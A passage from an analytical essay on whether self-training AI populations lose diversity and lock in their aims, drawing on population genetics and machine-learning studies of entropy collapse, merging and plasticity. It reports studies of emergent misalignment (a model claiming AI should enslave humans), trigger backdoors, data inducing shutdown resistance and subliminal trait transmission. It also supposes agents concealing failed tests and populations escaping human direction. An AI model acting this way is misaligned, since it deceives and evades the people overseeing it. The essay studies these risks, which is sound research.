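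Such influence may also be hard to notice. In another experiment, a model that summarised long articles and a model that paraphrased short texts trained only on each other's kind of data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but both scored better on the other model's kind of input. Developers who test each new model in a lineage only on its usual tasks could miss a change that came from another model.

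### Blending parents or keeping them distinct

A successor can also have several parents. The simplest way to combine them is to train the successor on the average of their outputs, which Gilestro compares to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would dilute a rare useful variant with each cross until it practically disappeared.

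Suppose that one agent in ten has learned to warn users about misleading tests and does so in 10 per cent of its transcripts. A successor trained on 200 transcripts from one randomly chosen parent has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. If the 200 transcripts are drawn at random from all ten agents, the chance rises to 87 per cent. The behaviour's expected share of the training data is 1 per cent in both cases, so blending makes it more likely to survive, but more diluted when it does.

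For very rare behaviours, blending doesn't improve survival. If the one agent gives the warning in only one transcript in 2,000, the chance that it appears in the successor's training data is about 1 per cent with either method. Gilestro proves the general result that averaging over N parents makes a rare item N times more likely to be in the mixture but N times less frequent when it is there, so the effects cancel.

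Dilution could be more serious for an aim. A successor that copies proportions would give the warning 1 per cent of the time, but one that adopts the single rule that best fits its data would probably drop it. An aim that one lineage in ten held firmly could then disappear from all ten after one round of blending, even though the shared transcripts still contained traces of it.

The alternative is a "union", which keeps each item at the strength it has in the parent where it is strongest. In Gilestro's simulations, each parent added to the union improved the survival of rare items. A union requires a verifier to identify which parent to follow. The verifier can run a test for a skill, but someone has to decide which parent's aim is worth keeping.

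#### Merging the weights

Developers already combine models by averaging their weights, which can dilute skills much as averaging outputs can. They can also keep several specialists intact and route each question to the one trained for it, which is a practical way to get the union of their skills.

Gilestro compared weight averaging with routing on specialists built from the same seven-billion-parameter model. On hard tasks, averaging reached 41 per cent accuracy, the same as the best single specialist, and routing reached 50 per cent. On easier tasks, a merged model reached 87 per cent, compared with 81 for its best parent. Averaging is therefore not always harmful, but it does the most harm when the specialists have difficult skills that it would weaken.

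Repeated merging did much more damage. In another experiment, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations, while also training on some examples of their old skills. Lineages that never merged reached 80 per cent accuracy. Those that merged with another lineage in every generation fell from 65 to 27 per cent. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66 per cent. Lineages that kept only the merges that didn't lower their score reached 79 per cent.

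How much harm a merge did depended mainly on whether the parents answered the same kind of question in different ways, for example if one used "yes" and "no" and the other used "1" and "2". Models that had trained for a long time on separate skills merged without harm. In a test where two parents had learned opposite conventions, the merged model got at most 16 per cent of the disputed questions right, while each parent got at least 23 per cent right. However, conflicting conventions did not explain when repeated merging failed, since one population collapsed before the conflicting skills had been introduced.

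These experiments measured skills, but opposed aims might cause the same kind of conflict. If one lineage asks for permission before deleting a file and another deletes it immediately, their merged successor cannot do both. It might follow one parent or behave in a way that neither would. Disagreements between the parents' answers to the same questions partly predicted the loss from merging, with a rank correlation of 0.45, but the distance between their weights had no detectable predictive value.

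### How different the founders would be

A population can keep differences between its lineages only if it starts with them or develops them later. If a few existing models founded the population, its initial variety would depend on how much those models differ.

Models from different companies often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs, on a scale where unrelated answers usually scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

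Schaeffer and colleagues quantified their objection to that baseline. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the level the original study used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, but neither study collected human answers for comparison.

Counting the ideas in models' answers shows how similar they are more clearly than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and collected 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, and in 90.2 per cent of the answers the original researchers had collected from 43 other models. The remaining answers included many less common images, such as pickpockets and glaciers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so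 these figures probably overstate how similar the models are in general.

It is uncertain why different models produce similar outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests shared data sources or contamination with other models' output. Contamination would mean that today's models already learn from each other, and in the island model even a little exchange can keep populations similar. But training on similar human text with similar graders could also make models alike without any exchange.

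Gilestro gives a formula that shows how much similarity matters. If each founder has a trait with probability q, and ρ measures how strongly the founders' traits are correlated, the chance that at least one of N founders has it is

ρq + (1 − ρ) × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

If a trait has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in any one model, at least one of five independent founders would have it 83 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between founders, the figure drops to 41 per cent, not much better than the 30 per cent for a single founder. Copying these five models into a thousand lineages would not add any trait that all five lacked, although later errors or training could.

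A founder that gives a common answer may still be able to give others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. Giving the members of a population different instructions and tasks might therefore bring out variety that the founders rarely showed, and separate lineages could then preserve it.

None of this gives a value of ρ for the models' aims, which could be much more or less alike than their metaphors. Asking every founder the same questions would help estimate this correlation, but only if the questions included situations in which different aims lead to different behaviour.

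## The argument that lost diversity fixes aims in place

A species that has lost most of its genetic diversity has little left with which to adapt, and a similar argument applies to AI lineages. It has three premises:

1. Selection can change a population's aims only by favouring some existing variants over others.
2. Self-training removes variants.
3. No new variants enter.

If all three claims are true, the aims of a self-training population eventually stop changing, whatever pressures act on it. Whether new variants can enter, for example through further training, is a separate question, because the claims about selection and self-training could each be false either way.

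### Selection works on differences in score

A grader multiplies each answer's share by an exponential of its score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, use the same rule, token by token, to analyse reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check:

new share of x ∝ p(x) × exp(η × r(x)),

where p is the old share, r is the score and η is the strength of one training step. When η is small, exp(η × r) is close to 1 + η × r. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 1, each share has changed by

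η × p(x) × (r(x) − average r).

Answers that score above average grow, and the rest shrink. Now take any measurable trait z, such as whether an answer discloses a failed test. Multiplying each change in share by z and adding up gives

change in average z = η × covariance of z and r.

If the trait is the score itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

change in average r = η × variance of r.

The geneticist Ronald Fisher published the biological version in 1930 as his fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In 1970 George Price gave a more general equation that holds for selection of any strength:

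change in average z = (covariance of w and z) / (average w) + transmission term.

Here w is the relative number of copies a variant leaves, which for a grader is exp(η × r). The transmission term is the average difference between a parent's trait and its copy's, weighted by w. It is zero for a learner that copies exactly. Premise 1 correctly describes the covariance term, but any training that directly gave every member a new aim would appear in the transmission term.

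Selection therefore needs variation in scores, not just variation among agents. Suppose that half of a population's agents aim to inform users and half aim to please them, and that both write reports that get full marks. The covariance between aim and score is zero, so selection doesn't change the mix of aims while the reports score equally. If the population then adopts a grader that scores the two groups differently, selection begins at full speed. Aims that stay constant under one grader can still change under the next, because the variation remains.

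An aim can also shift without being scored if it correlates with something that is scored. For example, OpenAI's reward for playful language also led its models to mention goblins more often. The shift stops once all the scores are equal, even if the aims still differ.

### Why near-collapse only delays change

Suppose a grader prefers one behaviour to the alternative by two to one. By Price's equation, the behaviour's share p increases by p(1 − p)/(1 + p) in one round. A behaviour at 50 per cent gains almost 17 percentage points, while one at 0.1 per cent gains only a tenth of a point.

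| Starting share | Share after one round | Rounds until it reaches half | Chance that it appears in 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0 | practically 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 4 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 7 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 17 | 0.2% |

Cutting a rare variant's starting share tenfold delays its spread by only three or four rounds, though a nearly uniform population would still look rigid to anyone who watched it for only a few rounds.

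With unlimited samples, a population can reverse the effects of selection in the same number of rounds that produced them. For example, if a grader gives double weight to concealment for 20 generations, agents that started out disclosing 70 per cent of their failed tests will disclose them in only about two transcripts in a million. If a new grader then gives double weight to disclosure, the rate returns to exactly 70 per cent after another 20 generations, though it stays close to zero for the first dozen or so.

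Finite samples can make this delay permanent. With 200 transcripts per generation, disclosure would almost certainly have disappeared long before the grader changed, leaving the new grader no disclosing transcripts to select. With 2.27 million, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, about five disclosing transcripts would remain on average, and the reversal would probably succeed. The two cases differ only in sample size, with the same selection and the same expected share of disclosing transcripts.

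The last column of the table shows the same danger for a behaviour that starts out rare. When 0.1 per cent of transcripts contain the behaviour, 82 per cent of batches of 200 don't contain it at all. By a rough calculation, if each model writes only 200 transcripts and the two-to-one grader weights those, the behaviour takes over about 15 lineages in a hundred and vanishes from the others. Gilestro compares such losses to Muller's ratchet, in which a population without sexual recombination can lose its fittest variants one after another with no way to rebuild them. Any remedy therefore has to be applied while a copy of the behaviour still exists somewhere.

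A behaviour that doesn't appear in a small sample may be rare rather than lost. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a language model gave no correct answer in its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65 per cent of them at least once. Some of these successes would have come from repeated attempts alone, since a model that is right 5 per cent of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. However, average accuracy on these problems also rose, so luck doesn't account for the whole improvement. An aim that doesn't appear in a few sampled answers may therefore still be present for selection to act on.

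### Reinforcement learning that runs out of variety

The best-known machine-learning evidence for premise 1 comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Researchers track a model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training, and that performance levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relation

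R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given setup. At zero entropy, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. The gain still available at any point is a × (e^H − 1). Since e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, the remaining gain is proportional to the number of alternatives beyond the first. According to a summary on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025), the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73 per cent of the entropy and produced 76 per cent of the final gain.

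The covariance result explains the fall in entropy. With the logarithm of an answer's own probability as the trait,

change in H = −η × covariance of log p and r.

Entropy falls when the answers that score well are the ones the model already favours, and rises when rare answers score well. Cui and colleagues derived a version of this for single tokens, then restricted how much training could change the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and score. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for an open-source training library, reports that one such method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did after entropy under ordinary training had levelled off. With this method, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 40.6 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.6 per cent under ordinary training. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged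 52.2 per cent, compared with 45.8.

Later studies provide evidence against the claim that a model must lose entropy to perform better. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for variety that switched on whenever a model's entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition kept rising, and it overtook an otherwise similar model whose entropy had collapsed. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result. Under ordinary training, entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps and the test score stopped improving, while a model trained to keep its entropy stable kept improving.

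These results contradict the formula but support the premise behind it. If a model had stopped improving only because it had nothing left to learn, keeping its variety should not have helped. The models that kept their variety improved more, so the others had probably stalled before reaching their limit.

Entropy is a crude measure of the variety that matters, though. Chen and colleagues find that lowering entropy does not by itself improve performance. They also note that the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy when rewards are random, but in practice entropy does change because training caps the size of each update. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with six reinforcement-learning methods and found no consistent relation between final entropy and accuracy. For every method, entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful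 ones, so high entropy can mostly reflect variety among wrong answers.

The variance of the score is a better guide. Many of these methods, including the one used to train Olmo 3, score each attempt relative to its group, so a group whose attempts all score the same has no effect on the model. If a model attempts each problem eight times and succeeds half the time, fewer than 1 per cent of groups have identical scores. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups do, and training has almost stopped because the model already succeeds on nearly every attempt.

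Training can stop for the same reason when a model is doing badly. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. The model had begun writing until it hit the length limit, and only 1 per cent of its answers still ended in the required form. Because nearly every attempt failed, most updates gave the model no differences in score to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero. This could happen even if the failed attempts were unlike one another. A population could get stuck with a bad aim in the same way if its grader gave every transcript the same score.

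These experiments all measure how far a model gets under one reward, so they don't show whether lost diversity makes its aims harder to change when the reward changes. A direct test would let a model's entropy collapse, switch to a reward for something else, and compare how quickly that model and one that had kept its variety adapt.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Research on continual learning does change the task. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of small problems, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early problems. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the problems had not become harder. Researchers call this decline in the ability to learn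 new problems loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting old ones.

Here the network loses variety among its own units. In related experiments, many units stopped responding to almost all inputs, and the rest became more alike. Dohare and colleagues prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases.

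*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests for the same effect in models closer to today's. The researchers trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually all the models became slower, the two smallest right after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. It also appeared when the languages were mixed together throughout training, so sudden changes of task were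 not necessary to cause it.

A lineage could lose plasticity over many generations if it kept training the same weights, but the loss would not accumulate if each generation restarted from the same base model. Even when the loss does accumulate, it is a poor explanation for fixed aims.

Successors that lost the ability to acquire new aims would also struggle to acquire new skills, because the loss affects all learning. A population that noticed this would try to repair it. *FIRE* (2026) found that partly reinitialising a language model's weights helped it to continue learning, while a complete reset did no better than no reset because it erased what the model had learned. A population that partly reinitialised its successors to make them better at chemistry would also make their aims easier to change.

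A network that has lost plasticity can still change its behaviour. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk under conditions that never changed. It improved for about three million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode and could not relearn how to walk.

Current language models also seem far from this state. Roe and colleagues' seed models acquired strong traits from a couple of dozen examples, after pretraining on far more text than any model in the Vietnamese experiment.

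### Whether collapse can be undone

A stronger claim is that a population that has lost its variety stays uniform even after the cause has gone. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that it applies to most systems that amplify their own output, including self-trained AI models, and that late attempts to restore variety therefore fail. Their equation for the share of a variant s, out of N variants, is

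new share = (1 − β) × p(s)^α / (sum of p^α) + β/N.

The exponent α measures how strongly the system favours what is already common, and equals 1/T for a model that samples at temperature T. A fraction β of each generation's data comes from outside and contains every variant equally often. Truong and Truong prove that an even mixture of variants is stable only if

α < 1/(1 − β).

Above that threshold, one variant suddenly makes up most of the total. In the main example, with 50 variants and β at 0.3 per cent, the threshold is 1.003, and that variant's share jumps from 2 to about 82 per cent.

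For the collapse to be irreversible, the concentrated state would have to survive once α had dropped back below the threshold. It does survive, but only just below. By direct calculation from their equation, both states are stable only for α between about 1.0013 and 1.0030, or temperatures between 0.997 and 0.999. If the lineage returns to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, α equals 1 and the update becomes

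new share = (1 − β) × p(s) + β/N.

Each generation then closes 0.3 per cent of the gap between each variant's share and an even split. Closing half the gap takes about 231 generations, so recovery is slow, but nothing prevents it. The paper is also inconsistent about hysteresis. It includes a remark that the even mixture is the only stable state anywhere below the threshold, which would rule hysteresis out.

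Truong and Truong support the theory with a two-layer network that had a vocabulary of 50 tokens. They also observed two stable states in this network, but only within 3 per cent of the threshold. That would be little barrier to a population that could change its sampling temperature by more than 3 per cent.

The equation also covers only one kind of feedback. A fixed grader multiplies a variant's share by the same factor whether the variant is common or rare. Its selection is therefore reversible, as shown by the agents that returned to 70 per cent disclosure. A model that grades its own text for how typical it is does raise shares to a power. With the α of 1.25 from the earlier example, an even mixture would be unstable unless at least a fifth of the data came from outside.

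Even after collapse, aims in this model would not be fixed. Each of the 49 losing variants keeps a share of about 0.4 per cent because outside data keep supplying it. If a grader began to favour one of them by two to one, that variant would make up half of the output in about eight rounds. A population can therefore have low entropy for a long time and still change quickly under a new pressure.

### Whether aims narrow along with wording

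Premise 2, that self-training removes variants, is well supported for anything a successor learns from a finite sample. But the variants that disappear may not be aims, because wording and behaviour can become less varied while the aims behind them stay as varied as before.

The closest evidence comes from studies that separate a model's wording from its method. Yu and colleagues used a model to sort correct solutions by mathematical strategy, and checked its sorting against human judgements. They calculated an effective number of strategies, which is e^H with H measured over strategies instead of tokens. In the runs they could score, models kept between 84 and 99.9 per cent of their original effective number after training. The lowest figures, 84 and 86 per cent, came from a training method that had driven the entropy of the wording close to zero early on. At first sight, this suggests that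 a model can lose nearly all its variety of wording and still keep most of its variety of strategy.

That reading may be too optimistic, because the effective number of strategies cannot fall below one. If the original model used an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, a collapse to a single strategy would still count as keeping 83 per cent. The smaller model trained with this method also solved fewer problems at least once in 64 attempts, falling from 92.8 per cent before training to 85.6 per cent after. All of these results come from one run per method, in one family of models.

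A model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some models became less certain about each token during reinforcement learning while their final answers became more concentrated. In total across the models tested, more questions lost a correct solution than gained one.

A strategy that has disappeared from a model's output may still exist in its weights. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used arithmetic problems with several valid solutions to test whether training had damaged the model's ability to carry out the alternatives or only its tendency to begin them. The study compared the probability of each token early and late in training across 1,530 pairs of valid solutions. The largest single drop came at the first number, which determines the type of solution. The study also inserted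 a short opening from an alternative solution into the model's own failed attempts, and the model then completed a valid solution 17.6 per cent of the time. Part of the lost variety therefore came from how solutions start, and a short opening could restore it.

An aim could survive in the same way, but none of these studies measured aims, and inferring from strategies to aims is a large step. Two strategies for solving a mathematics problem serve the same end, and a reward for correct answers gives both full marks. Different aims may also earn the same marks for years, then lead to different behavior in a situation the grader has never scored.

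It is also unclear whether a variety of aims would exist within one model or only across several. A single model may have just one aim, however varied its text, so a lineage with one model per generation may have no variety of aims to lose. In a population, aims could differ between models, and losing that variety would depend on whether successors were trained on a shared pool of outputs.

### Keeping an aim on purpose

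Aims can also become stable for reasons other than lost variety. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let institutions preserve almost any set of values for millions of years or longer. The report does not predict that they will, and it assumes that people or AI systems would by then know how to give a system the values they intend.

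The first part of the argument is that an institution could save an entire AI system that judges new situations by the original values, keep copies in many places and repair them with error correction. Suppose it stores three copies, and each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each. If the institution uses the value that at least two copies share, the chance that a given bit is wrong falls to about three in a trillion. A trained successor, by contrast, is never an exact copy of the model before it.

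AI systems can drift from the stored values they act on. Forethought says human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same were true of AI systems, learning new facts might sometimes shift their values. The proposed remedies are to reset systems often to a well-tested state, to consult a fresh copy of the original before important decisions, and to have many systems judge a question independently and follow the majority. At the extreme, an institution could forbid lines of thought that might change its values, or stop technological progress altogether. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

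Deliberate preservation keeps a chosen aim, while lost variety fixes whatever aim drift or selection has reached. In the bell-curve model, that aim is typically about one original standard deviation from the starting one, and under a grader it is whichever aim scored best. But if the choice of what to preserve came after the aims had drifted, the population might save the drifted version and protect it just as carefully.

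Suppose that every agent in a uniform population always discloses failed tests, and that a faulty round of training lowers every agent's disclosure rate to 60 per cent. Uniformity does not bring the rate back up, but an institution with a saved copy of the earlier agents could detect the change and reset the population.

Losing variety can even make it harder to preserve aims deliberately. If each of eleven systems has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 questions. If all eleven have learned the same mistakes from the same data, the majority is wrong as often as a single system, on one question in ten. For this reason, Forethought's proposal calls for systems with slightly different backgrounds, but a population that had trained for many generations on a shared pool of its own transcripts might have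 no such differences left.

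## How a uniform population could still change its aims

A population whose members all behave alike may still train on new material, meet unfamiliar situations and compete with rivals. Any of these could change its aims, so the rigidity argument's third premise, that no new variants enter the population, may not hold.

### Training on text the model would not have written

Selection can only raise the share of answers a model already gives, but supervised training makes any text in the training set more probable, including text the model would almost never have produced.

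*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning made models right more often on a single attempt at mathematics problems, but nearly all the problems they could solve were ones the original model could also solve with enough attempts. Distillation, which is training on a stronger model's worked solutions, extended the range of problems models could solve. However, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that when a small model learned a new style of reasoning without new knowledge, its accuracy rose from 60 to 68 per cent but its range did not grow.

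Fine-tuning can also give a model new behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the intent behind the examples as well as their content. The rate depends on the questions, and Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits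 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

Much smaller datasets can have side effects too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour on other topics. They collected 6,575 such datasets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read some of the datasets predicted the side effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86 per cent, so AI systems might screen their own training data better than people can. The search kept only datasets that changed the model's behaviour, even if the effect was small, so the collection does not show how often ordinary data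 has side effects.

Pretraining text can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 9 per cent when about 1 per cent of the text described AI systems behaving well, and rose to 51 per cent when about the same share described them behaving badly.

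That 1 per cent still came to more than five billion tokens, with thousands of documents matched to each question. On questions without matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the bad ones had no effect. After later training as an assistant, the benefit of the good examples remained, but the model trained on the bad ones was less misaligned than the ordinary model.

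The spread of a trait to new topics, which makes it better evidence of an aim, is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic and tested them on others. The results roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope β measures how closely the new topic follows the trained one. For each pair of topics, the models mostly lay near one line, and changes to the learning rate or length of training only moved them along it. Restricting training to a model's last three layers did change the slope. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. Sycophancy spread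 almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, so a model that learned to flatter users about the law flattered them about money nearly as much.

#### Where a closed loop would get new examples

All of these examples came from outside the model being trained. In a closed loop, the population would have to generate its own examples, and if it only sampled its usual behaviour, the examples would show that same behaviour.

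A uniform population could, however, instruct a copy to behave differently. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued lists of numbers, deleted the instruction, and trained other models on the lists. Those models then gave some misaligned answers, most often when the question resembled the training format. A uniform population could create a new variant in the same way, perhaps accidentally, by training on transcripts of copies playing attackers in a security exercise. The attacker role might not spread far, because *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that a behaviour learned under a system prompt spreads less the further that prompt is from the model's default character.

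Model-written data may also be particularly effective at changing a model's behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did, in up to 10 per cent of responses.

#### Whether these variants are really new

A defender of the rigidity argument can reply that such training only brings out something already in the model. Nadaf gives the best evidence for this. He ran identical answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. Across four unrelated subjects, the difference lay largely along the same few directions. When he removed those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning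 run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When he added them to the original model, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

The experiment used only one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have blocked more than a reckless character. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterward.

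If Nadaf is right, the premise is still literally true, since nothing new has entered, but the conclusion does not hold. A population could behave uniformly for a thousand generations while its weights still held characters it never displayed, and a small dataset could make one of them the default. To prevent this, self-training would have to erase those characters from the weights as well as from the behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, but nobody appears to have tested whether long self-training does the same.

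### Situations that the training data never settled

Behavior can also change without new training. Suppose every agent in a population reports every failed test to its user, and every user has been human. Some agents may have learned to inform whoever requested the work, and others to inform humans. Both rules fit every transcript. Once the population escapes human direction and the agents work for one another, those with the first rule keep reporting failures and those with the second stop, even though the training data were uniform.

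Models that look equivalent can still behave differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction reversed repeatedly from one copy to another. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

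If each agent already had a definite rule about whom to inform, the new situation revealed the agents' aims rather than changing them. In that case, their uniform transcripts were never evidence that they shared an aim, let alone a fixed one. If training had not given them such a rule, the new situation settled their aims for the first time.

Either way, some agents report failures in the new situation and others do not, so a grader can select between them. This resembles what biologists call cryptic genetic variation, inherited differences that have no visible effect until the environment changes.

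A more serious limit is that each kind of situation is new only once. The population's first responses enter its training data, and later models can learn from them. In a stable environment, new kinds of situations would gradually run out. But a population that kept building more capable successors would keep creating them, because each generation could do things that no earlier transcript covered.

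### When every copy makes the same mistake

A uniform population has no dissenting members to notice when something goes wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often language-model agents made the same forecasting errors. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two agents, N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Agents that ran the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. For agents running different models, the correlation was 0.40, so ten were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5.

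These figures concern forecasts, but the same dependence could affect aims. Suppose a persuasive argument has a 1 per cent chance of converting any given model to a new aim. If ten lineages respond independently, the chance that it converts more than half of them is about one in five billion, but if all ten run the same model and respond identically, the chance is one in a hundred. Over a hundred such arguments, the chance that at least one converts all ten identical lineages is 63 per cent.

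Uniformity here makes conversions happen together, but it does not make any single agent easier to persuade, and the expected number of conversions per argument is the same in both cases. Real copies respond less uniformly than this because they sample their answers at random and have different conversations. An argument usually affects only the conversation where it appears, unless the transcript reaches the training data. A bad training update is more dangerous because it reaches every copy that runs the new weights.

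Using several models may offer less protection than one would expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and it warns that similar agents may oversee one another poorly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, concludes that adding models from more providers does not address the main cause of the agents' correlated failures.

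An altered model could also spread its misalignment to others through subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training a model on number sequences from a misaligned GPT-4.1 could cause misalignment even after researchers removed every answer containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

The same uniformity would let a correction reach every member at once, if something detected the fault. Shared error explains how a change in aims could affect every member without opposition, but a bad update, an argument or an unfamiliar situation still has to start the change.

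### Hanson's argument about weak selection between cultures

The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument about human societies that nearly reverses the rigidity argument. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which leaves the road if the driver's corrections are too weak for the speed and the bends. He argues that cultures stay adaptive only if they have enough variety and selection among them to offset environmental change and internal drift. His use of "drift" is broader than random drift from finite samples, because it also includes predictable movement, such as a return to natural human inclinations that culture had suppressed.

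According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease put them under heavy pressure, and neighbours quickly replaced any culture whose norms had become harmful to it. Today, he says, a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and activists change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Technology and business practices still improve because individuals and firms can vary them on their own. But a person can't easily depart from shared norms alone, so improving those norms requires competition between whole cultures. Hanson thinks falling fertility is the most plausible sign that shared norms have drifted.

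A simple calculation, which is not Hanson's, shows why competition matters. Give each culture a number x for the distance between its norms and the best-adapted ones, and let x change each generation by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that a culture leaves successors in proportion to exp(−x²/20), so one that is a single unit off leaves about 5 per cent fewer than the best. With very many cultures, the variance V settles where drift and selection balance:

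V = (V + 1) / (1 + (V + 1)/10).

The solution is about 2.7, so cultures typically stay within 1.6 units of the best norms. A single culture without rivals is typically 10 units away after 100 generations and 32 after 1,000, because there is no variety between groups to keep its norms from drifting.

#### Whether the argument applies to copied software

Unlike human cultures, software can save an exact copy of its norms, and a model with frozen weights does not drift internally. Hanson's argument therefore applies only to populations whose members keep training or changing in some other way.

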